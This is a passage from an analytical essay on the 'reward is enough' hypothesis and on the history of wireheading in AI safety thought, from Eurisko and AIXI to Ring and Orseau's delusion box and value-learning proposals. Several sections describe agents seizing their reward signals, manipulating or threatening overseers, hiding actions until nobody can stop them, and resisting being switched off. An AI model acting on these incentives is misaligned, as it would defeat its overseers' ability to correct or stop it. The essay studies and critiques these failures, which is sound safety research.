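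*Reward is Enough* uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. In Go, this DeepMind program's only reward was the result of each game. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, but AlphaZero learned all of these from that one signal and discovered new opening sequences. Go is a simple environment compared with a forest, however. McGill slides on the paper, which have the same title, call it a thought experiment and say that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

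The abilities an agent needs to maximize reward therefore depend on its environment. In the one-state office, a reward for cans teaches the robot only to search. In a real office, with closed doors and people who might help, earning the same reward could require far more. But a rich environment may also contain shortcuts. The kitchen robot could clean only before inspections, and the can robot could press its counter, so maximizing reward may not require the abilities the designer had in mind.

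### How this differs from the reward hypothesis

In a footnote to *Reward is Enough*, Silver and his co-authors warn readers not to confuse their hypothesis with the older reward hypothesis. The reward hypothesis says that every goal has a suitable reward. Their own says that, in a rich environment, many different rewards would each be enough to produce the abilities of intelligence.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if no reward function captures the office manager's feelings about cans and quiet, a squirrel may still need a good memory to avoid hunger. Conversely, a world might have a reward for every goal but be so simple that maximizing any of those rewards takes no intelligence. Counterexamples such as the two-room task therefore count against the reward hypothesis but barely affect the newer one.

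In the paper, Silver and his co-authors separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They also accept that experience cannot supply everything. A newborn gazelle needs some innate knowledge, for example, because it may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

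### Roitblat on circularity and selection

About six weeks after the paper appeared online, Herbert Roitblat replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the paper's argument is circular because it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then uses reward maximization to explain intelligence. Roitblat compares this to a Molière joke in which a student explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

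Sutton partly concedes the charge with the phrase "almost by definition." If intelligence is the ability to maximize reward, then maximizing reward can't also explain it. But whether a squirrel could stay fed without memory or planning is an empirical question. The broader claim, that earning high reward in a rich environment requires most of the abilities on the list, would be false if a system did so with few of them.

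The claim is harder to test on animals, because nobody knows exactly what their rewards are. The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Skinner on this point, according to TechTalks. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner had to assume that the person had previously been rewarded for responding that way to some feature of the painting. But the person might just as well have said "crooked" or suggested lunch.

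Hanson raised a similar difficulty with Sutton, citing experiments from the 1970s in which animals kept pressing a lever for food even though researchers had put a bowl of free food at the back of the box. Sutton replied that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include intrinsic ones, such as the value of understanding the world. He may well be right, but if a theorist can add a new reward whenever an animal does something unexpected, no behaviour can count against the theory.

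Roitblat's other objection is that reward can only select among actions that a learner already produces. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Genes supply the raw material for selection in evolution, as programmers do in AI. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of the game, a representation of the board, a set of possible moves, a search method and a copy of itself as an opponent. Roitblat doubts that it could have learned Monopoly, let alone every other task.

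When Hanson suggested that the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world, Sutton told AIhub, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." A statement of a problem need not explain where solutions come from, any more than the rules of chess explain how to play well. This defends the main hypothesis against Roitblat's second objection, but not the conjecture about learning agents. If correct, that conjecture would offer "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence, and anyone who follows that pathway needs raw material as well as reward.

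### Does a squirrel have one goal?

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to representing reward as a single number. They agree that such a reward could produce some abilities, including imitation and basic language use. But animals have several drives that work on different timescales, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours.

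They consider whether the brain might convert these drives into a common currency, and reply that the exchange rate keeps changing, because food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is not a strong objection to scalar reward, because the reward may depend on the animal's state. In Juechems and Summerfield's formula, for example, a drink gives more reward when the animal is thirsty, but the reward is still a single number.

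They have a better argument against combining objectives with fixed weights. Suppose one office plan scores 10 for cans and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always has a weighted total of 4, while one of the other plans always has at least 5. No choice of weights therefore selects the compromise, though a more complex formula could.

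Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. A robot that receives one number for cans and another for quiet can learn about both at once, and change its behaviour quickly if the manager's priorities change. A robot that has only received the combined number has to learn again. This is a good reason to build agents with several rewards, but it does not show that one reward could never produce intelligence.

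Sutton's reply, again to Hanson, was that people only seem to have several goals. Someone may want both a fancy car and a nice home but have to choose between them, and people are good at making such choices. He allowed that reward might have more than one dimension, but said he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. But making trade-offs doesn't prove that people have a single goal, because an agent with several rewards would also have to choose one action at a time.

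Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, and they find it concerning that Silver and his co-authors call for artificial general intelligence without acknowledging the danger. They would give machines several explicit objectives, including safety, and have overseers review the trade-offs, though they admit that this might not keep a superhuman machine manageable. Their worry does not count against the hypothesis, because the pebble collector is most dangerous if it would learn as much from pursuing pebbles as Silver and his co-authors claim.

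### A reward that users can adjust

Even if almost any reward could produce intelligence, someone has to choose one. Silver and Sutton (2025) discuss this choice in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which argues that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. They think systems that learn from human text and ratings will improve only so far. For example, an expert who judges a cake recipe before anyone has baked it will not reward a better recipe if she does not recognize that it is better. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether the people who ate the cake found it tasty.

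Their example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. This supports their case for experience, but it also supports Roitblat's point about selection, since people supplied the starting material.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not look like a general assistant that people can steer. They therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, select relevant measurements and combine them into one number. For a user who asks to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would adjust the network. This would create two levels of optimization, with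 the user's satisfaction as the higher goal and the combined measurements as the reward from which the agent learns. Sorg's thesis had the same structure, with one reward function to evaluate the agent and another to guide it.

Suppose the network first calculates reward by adding hours of sleep to thousands of steps. A day with eight hours of sleep and 6,000 steps scores 14, while one with five hours and 12,000 steps scores 17, so the agent nags its user to walk late into the night. When she complains that she is exhausted, the network triples the weight on sleep. The first day now scores 30 and the second 27, so the agent lets her go to bed.

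Silver and Sutton hope users could correct more serious mistakes in the same way. If an agent were maximizing paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as there is none when people set goals for one another.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align this kind of agent, replied that the proposal does not solve the central problem. Adjusting the weights helps only if some combination of the measurements is safe to maximize. In the fitness example, an agent powerful enough to force its user to exercise and sleep would score well under any of the weights. Byrnes also expects trial-and-error correction to work for a while and then fail, because a good enough planner would foresee the correction and treat it as an obstacle. It might hide its actions until nobody could stop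 it.

Byrnes adds that people have innate social drives, and that language models pick up much of their apparent kindness from human writing. An agent that learned almost entirely from measured consequences would have neither source of good behaviour, so somebody would have to design a reward that produced it. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

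Byrnes has not proved that every reward Silver and Sutton's network could produce would be dangerous, and their description of the network is too brief for anyone to check. But their reassurance depends on the agent accepting correction, and they don't explain why a very capable agent would. This omission matters more as agents approach the superhuman ability they predict.

### Sutton and Silver since 2025

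In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton repeated McCarthy's definition and called having a goal "the essence of intelligence". He denied that large language models have one, arguing that predicting the next word doesn't count because the prediction doesn't change the world. Patel objected that models with additional reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world, which an agent has to learn about by acting and observing the consequences.

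This test is stricter than the one in his 2016 essay, under which a system has a goal whenever that description helps an observer understand it. A language model that works through a long programming task probably passes the earlier test. Sutton now also requires that the goal concern the system's effects on the world. Even by that standard, the exception for mathematics is hard to limit to mathematics, because developers also train language models by running the code the models write and rewarding the results.

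When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." The reward might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel, perhaps with an additional reward for understanding the environment. This is consistent as a theory of intelligence, since the same ability can serve any goal, but it gives no guidance about which goals to choose. Patel suggested teaching AI good values, as parents teach their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on, though he supported teaching general principles and wanted any change to be voluntary.

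Silver is now trying to build what the theory describes. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver describes the company's mission as "making first contact with superintelligence". It has raised $1.1 billion in seed funding. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a system that will learn everything from its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

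That plan is stricter than AlphaProof's, which began with human proofs, so it would test the 2021 conjecture about learning agents more directly. The system is meant to learn in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". Silver's company will have to work out which environment would produce the most intelligent behaviour, a question he and his co-authors had set aside.

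## How did the idea enter early thinking about wireheading?

Writers on AI reached the idea of wireheading, or getting reward by taking control of its source, in two ways. Some started from rat experiments, science fiction and a computer program from the early 1980s, and drew little on reinforcement learning. Others started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes reward by definition.

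### From a rat's lever to a novelist's word

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their brains. The current acted on the brain directly, whereas food acts through the senses. The current was a reinforcer by Skinner's definition because it made lever-pressing more frequent, and Olds and Milner used the term "positive reinforcement" in their paper's title.

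Olds and Milner's finding is more about habit than motive. They had implanted the electrodes and supplied the lever. A rat can learn to press a lever because current followed its earlier presses, without knowing that it has a reward system, let alone planning to take it over.

The word "wirehead" comes from fiction. Larry Niven described people who run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains in a novella published in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and later titled "Death by Ecstasy". One of them seems to have starved to death while plugged in, though the detective, an old friend, refuses to believe that he would have chosen this. Spider Robinson returned to the subject in his 1982 novel *Mindkiller*. In both stories, the current displaces things the person would otherwise want, such as food.

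Researchers later took up the word. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy called direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre a well-known concept in neuroscience and examined the corresponding problem in machines. He described the problem as keeping the "reward (utility) function" intact. That phrase equates reward with utility, but much of the disagreement about wireheading depends on which of them a machine maximizes.

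### A rule that took credit for others' work

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts, and could also write heuristics of its own. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth. One of the first that Eurisko wrote, h59, soon had a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. In a passage quoted in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), Lenat recalls that his group could not at first understand what h59 was doing so well. They found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, h59 put its own name down as one of the discoverers.

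Suppose ten heuristics each find two valuable conjectures, and a heuristic earns one point for every conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. If h59 finds none but adds its name to all twenty, it gets 20 points while the others get 2 each. The scoring rule may have been sensible, but h59 had corrupted the record the rule used.

Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that h59 represented its own Worth or aimed to raise it. Eurisko generated rules and scored them, and a rule that happened to put its name on other rules' work scored highest. In Mikulik's terms, the scoring process had optimized h59 for Worth without h59 optimizing for anything.

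Lenat's group could not just add a safeguard, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have changed the safeguard too. After Eurisko had broken its own scoring, the group eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Fifteen years later, Sutton and Barto put a similar restriction into the definition of a problem.

A second fault in Eurisko corrected itself. During an experiment, the program produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko eliminated this heuristic among the first because it was also machine-made.

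### Yudkowsky's case against inevitable wireheading

In *Creating Friendly AI*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "wirehead", which he took from Niven and Robinson. His glossary defines a wirehead AI as one that has substituted the indicator of success for the goal itself. He also used the term for cases like h59, in which part of a system cheats by assigning itself desirability. Neither sense requires a reward signal from an environment.

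He mainly argued against the belief that wireheading is inevitable. Some people reasoned that every mind ultimately seeks pleasure, so any superintelligence would maximize its own. Others made the stronger claim that "any indicator of success is the de facto supergoal of the system", where a supergoal is something a system values for its own sake. This is a very general form of the motivational claim, since it covers every measure of success and not just reward.

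Yudkowsky separated feedback from aims. He wrote that pain, in its most basic form, is negative feedback, which makes whatever mental event caused the trouble less likely to recur. A machine could get the same result by reasoning. If it slipped on a banana peel because it was distracted, it could decide to give more priority to the routines that had suggested looking at the floor. He also observed that actual pleasure arrives too late to affect the decision that led to it, though it may affect the next one.

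He then argued that the stronger claim leads to a regress. Suppose a mind has a counter for the goals it has achieved, and decides that its real goal is to increase the counter. By the same logic, he asked, why wouldn't it then replace the counter with its belief about the counter as its goal? This shows that an indicator does not automatically become the goal. But a designer can stop the regress by choosing one signal and building a machine to maximize it.

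His third argument has held up better. An AI that understands what its goal system is for will judge possible futures by its current goals. If it foresees its goal system breaking down and giving it enormous pleasure, it will think "Uh oh" and avoid that future.

Yudkowsky's argument protects a machine only if its goal already refers to something beyond the signal, as the can robot shows. Over ten steps, searching yields five cans on average, while pressing the can counter yields none but adds 10 to the reading. A robot that scores futures by the number of cans will search, but one that scores them by the counter's reading will press. Pressing does not count as a failure under the second robot's goal, because that goal is a higher reading.

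Yudkowsky called the problem of a self-modifying system ruining its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought Lenat's solution would work only for a while, because a mature AI would need to improve its goal system, so nobody could block changes to it forever. He proposed that an AI treat any change to its goal system as suspect until it could predict the consequences well enough to tell improvements from disasters.

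Reward entered this debate through the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had chosen reinforcement learning as his model of how brains work. In 2001 he proposed hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognize expressions of human happiness, and making those expressions their values. Yudkowsky criticized the idea in a draft chapter, and Hibbard objected. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. The proposal shares a weakness with the can counter. A machine that scores expressions of happiness can raise its score by changing what its recognizer detects, whether or not anybody is happy.

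### AIXI, an agent defined by its reward

Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, set out to define the ideal intelligent agent, at first without regard to how much computation it would need. His model, AIXI, combines planning of Bellman's kind with a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff that gives more weight to simpler explanations. In a later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter expressed the agent's choice of action at step $k$ in a single line:

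$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and $U$ is a general-purpose computer that runs it. A program counts only if, given the agent's actions, it produces the sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ being considered, including those the agent has already received. Its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit of length. The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the last step, $m$. The alternating sums and maxima mean that the agent works back from the last step to the present, averaging over what might happen next and picking the best action in each case.

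Suppose the can robot used this formula, and only two programs still fitted its experience. They differ only in the reward for each press of the can counter, which is 1 in a 10-bit program and 0 in a 12-bit program. (Real programs would be far longer.) The shorter program has four times the weight, so the robot treats it as 80% likely, and a press has an expected reward of 0.8, against 0.5 for a search. The robot therefore presses the counter. If it receives 0, the 10-bit program no longer fits and the robot goes back to searching. If it receives 1, it has no reason to search again.

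This robot differs from the one whose engineers froze its policy and disconnected its counter. Hutter put reward in the formula AIXI uses to choose each action, so the claim that AIXI pursues reward is true by definition. A result about AIXI does not by itself show what training produces in another kind of machine. AIXI also cannot be built, because nobody can compute the sum over all programs.

In the 2000 paper, Hutter called the feedback "credit" instead of reward. He concluded that every task requiring intelligence can naturally be formulated as maximizing some expected utility, by which he meant total credit. This is very close to the expressive claim and came four years before the date Taha gives for Sutton's reward hypothesis, so researchers were evidently reaching the idea through more than one line of work.

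### What Hutter thought such an agent would do

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), a longer exposition, Hutter used the word "reward" and explained why the agent should maximize it. He wrote that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward channel was supposed to give people control over the agent.

Hutter also warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent could increase its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He considered this a general problem with machines more intelligent than people, not just AIXI. If there were no people to manipulate, he added, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But he thought it would probably not do this, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the consequences.

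The comparison with drugs is reassuring only if seizing the reward shortens the agent's life. AIXI's formula does not include survival, which matters only because a machine that has stopped working collects no reward. Suppose engineers switch the can robot off for good after they notice it pressing its counter. With a discount factor of 0.9, six presses are worth about 4.7, less than the 5 for searching, but seven are worth about 5.2. A robot that expects to make seven presses before the engineers switch it off therefore does better by pressing. If it can stop them from ever switching it off, pressing is worth 10.

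Hutter's 2000 paper ends with a similar discussion of open questions but has no such warning. He seems to have noticed the problem, or at least decided to mention it, between the two versions.

### A measure of intelligence that counts seized reward

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the same framework into a definition of intelligence. They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, so they needed a way for the agent to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude any agent without language. So they gave the agent a signal that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent's goal is then "simply to maximise the amount of reward it receives".

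Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the goal of maximizing reward is fixed in one sense and flexible in another. An animal in training may always want treats, but the trainer can make the treats depend on any trick. The distinction is helpful as long as the trainer controls the treats. If the animal learns to open the cupboard where they are kept, it still wants treats but no longer has to do tricks to get them.

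Their measure adds up an agent's expected total reward $V$ in every computable environment $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment $\mu$, so simple environments count for more. To keep every total finite, Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment defines a goal by determining when rewards arrive.

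The can robot's office would qualify if it gave the usual rewards already discounted and divided by 10. Searching for cans would then score 0.5, while pressing the counter, if the robot could reach it, would score 1, twice as much. Wireheading cannot count as a failure under this definition, which does not distinguish between reward an agent earns and reward it seizes.

### Agents that would guard their counters

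Steve Omohundro also expected most advanced machines to leave their own measurements alone, for a stronger reason than Hutter gave. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that such systems would come to behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory, which choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and that almost all of them would then protect their utility functions from modification and their "utility measurement systems from corruption". He presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008 and later posted a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

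Suppose the can robot's utility is the number of cans it actually removes. Each search finds a can with probability 0.5 on the first floor and 0.2 on the second. If a faulty counter ticked at every step on the second floor, a robot that trusted it would move there and collect, on average, 0.3 fewer cans per step. A robot that understood this would want the counter repaired and, for the same reason, would refuse to press it.

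But if the robot's utility is the sum of the counter's readings, the fault increases its utility. The robot would still protect its "utility measurement", in that it would stop anybody from repairing the fault. So Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents whose utility refers to the world, but not for AIXI, whose utility is its reward input.

Tomasik (2014) also distinguishes simple learners that optimize raw input from agents whose goals depend on their beliefs about the world. He thinks both kinds can fake their reward signals, but suggests that many agents will avoid doing so because they are either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. He calls this argument speculative.

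### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau turned the question of whether AIXI would seize its reward into a formal argument. They objected that the usual models place the agent outside its environment, where it cannot interfere with its own inputs. Any real agent has considerable control over its immediate surroundings, which include its sensors. They modelled this control with a "delusion box".

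At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program. The action goes to the inner environment, which responds with an observation. The program goes to the box, which runs it on the observation and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. By choosing another program, the agent can make itself see anything it likes, and the inner environment has no access to what the box is doing. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

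The 1998 textbook's convention would rule such a box out, but Ring and Orseau treat it as part of the environment and ask who would use it. They compare four versions of AIXI, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it makes the box show | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | A reward of 1 at every step | Yes |
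| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | Observations that satisfy the goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | A sequence that is easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Nothing it could learn from | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has the simplest reason. Its reward is one of its inputs, so it can set the reward to the maximum. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box at the latest when its probability for the box, $P$, satisfies

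$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the reward it could expect per step without the box. For a can robot that earns 0.5 per step by searching, the threshold is two-thirds. This is a cautious limit, because it assumes that programming a box that does not exist earns nothing, and that in a world without a box the agent could otherwise earn the full reward of 1. If the robot knows that it will get 0.5 by searching in either world, it should try the box once the probability passes one-half.

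The goal-seeking agent has a goal other than reward, but Ring and Orseau define that goal in terms of what the agent observes. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a full bin, which would take 20 steps of work, or one step if the box fakes the image. The robot's utility halves with each step of delay, so the fake is worth $2^{19}$ times as much as the real thing. The robot should try the box even if it thinks there is only about one chance in 500,000 that the box is there. Replacing reward with a goal does not make the agent safer if a faked observation can satisfy the goal.

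The prediction-seeking agent's goal is to predict its next input correctly, which is hard in a real office full of people. It can instead have the box show it an endless series of zeros and predict every input correctly.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and it learns nothing new about the office from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the most suitable for artificial general intelligence. That seems too generous, because an agent that avoids deceiving itself is not necessarily useful or safe. This one has no interest in cans, is interested in people only as something to study, and might take the office apart to see how it works.

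Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are rigorous proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent, for example, concerns an ideal version that already knows its true environment. The result for the reinforcement-learning agent is the most secure of the four, since it follows almost directly from the agent's definition.

### How far would the can robot go?

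If the button is within the can robot's immediate reach, pressing it gives a return of 10, compared with 5 for searching. If the counter is in another room and the robot earns nothing on the way, the return from pressing is lower. With a discount factor of 0.9, a six-step walk reduces it to 5.3, still better than searching, but a seven-step walk reduces it to 4.8, so the robot stays where it is.

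Planning further ahead makes an agent better at long tasks, but also more willing to go out of its way to seize its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, searching is worth 50 and pressing the button is worth 100, so the robot should be willing to walk up to 68 steps to reach the button. AIXI does not discount within its lifetime. If it has 1,000 steps left, it should walk up to 499 steps to the button, because pressing it for the remaining steps earns more than the 500 it could expect from searching.

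The robot must also learn what the button does. A Q-learning robot has to press the counter by chance, perhaps several times, before it estimates a higher value for pressing than for searching. AIXI considers every program that fits its experience, so it could work out the connection after seeing a cleaner knock the counter just before a reward arrived. Ring and Orseau's agents are planners of this kind, so their argument requires only a high enough probability that the box exists.

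Yet Ring and Orseau remark that from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job", though the robot probably fails at the task its designers intended. Their delusion box is a part of the environment like any other, so an agent that programs it has found the best policy for that environment.

### From seizing reward to staying alive

Ring and Orseau then drop another usual assumption in models of agents, that the agent's code is protected from the environment. They let the environment read and rewrite that code, which makes the agent mortal, since the environment can replace it with a program that pursues a different goal or none.

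In the special case they analyse, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and always receives a reward of 0. While the original agent is intact, it can make the box deliver a reward of 1. It therefore receives the maximum reward at exactly those steps when its code is intact, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves identically to an agent whose only purpose is to survive, that is, to preserve its code.

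Suppose a robot pressing its counter has a 0.1% chance at each step that somebody will switch it off for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, this risk reduces the return only from 10 to 9.9, but with a discount factor of 0.999, it reduces the return from 1,000 to about 500. A farsighted robot could therefore double its return by eliminating the risk, and once its reward is at the maximum, it has no other way to increase that return.

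In his argument about drugs, Hutter expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but Ring and Orseau show that hacking the reward can leave survival as the agent's only remaining concern. They also observe that a reinforcement-learning agent would not lose touch with the world as an addict might, because it needs to change only the reward and can still use its other observations to watch for danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. A goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe state before using the delusion box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

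In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed wireheading as a form of perverse instantiation, his term for satisfying a goal in a way its designers did not intend. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to maximize its future reward signal short-circuits the reward pathway and holds the signal at its maximum. Bostrom did not expect such an AI to become harmless, because it could still use more resources to protect the signal or make it last longer. He had already developed Omohundro's drives into a general account of subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal, and protecting the signal fits that account well.

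### Documented influence and resemblance

Reference lists provide a rough test of where these ideas came from. The table compares five of the texts.

| Text | Formal framework | Relevant works cited | What it treats as wireheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Goals and subgoals, without a reward signal | Lenat, Niven and Robinson | An indicator of success replaces the goal, or part of a system assigns itself desirability |
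| Hutter, 2000 | AIXI, with feedback called "credit" | Kaelbling, Littman and Moore; Russell and Norvig | Does not raise it in the closing discussion |
| Hutter, 2003 | AIXI, with reward | Sutton and Barto; Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis; Kaelbling, Littman and Moore | Hacking into the reward feedback, without using the word |
| *Universal Intelligence*, 2007 | Expected reward over all computable environments | Sutton and Barto; Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis; Hutter | The measure does not separate seized from earned reward |
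| Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Four agents based on AIXI | Hutter, Schmidhuber, Solomonoff and their own work | Reprogramming one's own inputs, without using the word |

A missing citation is weak evidence, since people read books they don't cite. Reference lists can also change after a text first appears. The one in the later edition of Yudkowsky's text includes a work from 2002, so somebody must have revised it, and Hutter's exposition is dated January 2003 but lists works from 2004. The citations can still show which connections the authors acknowledged.

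The clearest connection is between AIXI and the delusion box. Ring and Orseau base their agents on Hutter's model, and two of the six works they cite are his. They do not cite Sutton and Barto, Yudkowsky or Omohundro.

Ring and Orseau's argument closely resembles an earlier one by Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, he had argued on the SL4 mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau may have known of this argument, but they could have reached it independently, because what AIXI would do with access to its reward input follows from its formula.

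Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites both Olds and Milner's 1954 paper on the brain experiments and Ring and Orseau's mathematical paper, and recommends Hibbard's own alternative to reward. By then "wireheading" covered a rat pressing a lever, a rule that took credit for others' discoveries, and an ideal agent that rewrites its inputs, though only the ideal agent has to plan how to seize its reward.

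Sutton and Barto's textbook had a mostly indirect influence. Hutter cited it in 2003 as one of several sources for decision theory, and recommended it as an introduction that needed no background knowledge. Legg and Hutter cited it for the framework in which an agent receives reward from an environment. But Hutter had already presented AIXI in the 2000 paper without citing the textbook, and his source there for reinforcement learning was the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore. He could have built the same model without the textbook, though probably not without the field it described.

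AIXI contributed much more to the formal argument. It took the convention that reward defines the task and made reward the quantity an agent calculates and pursues in any environment. By definition, an agent that plans for the signal itself will wirehead once it can control that signal. The word "wireheading", the first example in a working program, and the early arguments that a well-designed machine would refuse to wirehead all came from outside reinforcement learning.

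The 1998 textbook's passage about an agent that declares its own reward seems to have played no part in bringing the idea into early thinking about wireheading. Hutter recommended the book, but he cited no source when he warned that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback.

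## What repairs did alignment researchers propose?

An agent that plans to maximize its reward signal will take control of the signal if it can. Several researchers accepted this and looked for something else an agent could maximize. For example, if the can robot scores each plan by the cans it expects to collect rather than by the counter's reading, searching is still worth 5, but pressing the counter is worth 0 instead of 10.

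This works because a designer has already told the robot that cans matter and given it a way to recognize them. With a vaguer goal, such as a pleasant office, a designer may be unable to do either. Most of the proposals therefore let the agent learn its goal, which creates a new problem because the agent may be able to influence what it learns.

### Dewey's pool of possible goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal. It has a pool of candidate utility functions and chooses its action at step $k$ by

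$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, $h$ is a complete history that might follow from action $a$, and $U$ is one of the candidates. The agent scores each possible future with every candidate and weights each score by how probable that candidate would be if that future came about.

Suppose the manager wants the cans cleared either from the kitchen (probability 0.6) or from the print room (0.4). Each room has five cans, and the robot has time for only one room. Going straight to the kitchen has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 = 3. If asking the manager takes as long as collecting one can, the robot can then clear four cans from the right room, so asking has an expected utility of 4. The robot therefore asks without needing a bonus for doing so.

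Pressing the counter is worth 0 to this robot because neither candidate scores the counter's reading. *value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace.

The weak point is $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for deciding which goal a history supports. Somebody has to write this rule, and the history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent could influence which goal the rule selects. For example, a robot whose goal is whatever is written on a note on the fridge could write the note itself. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent have an incentive to choose their own values, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks this incentive.

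Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the incentive with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is the goal. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it should ask the mother to get the larger reward. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They call the process uninfluenceable if the child knows only that the parents agree, because asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child cannot change.

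Preventing an agent from biasing the outcome is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program normally gets its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards for the two sides. White's reward still comes up half the time, so the swap does not bias the result on average. But after the swap, the program gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

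### Hibbard and the agent's model of the world

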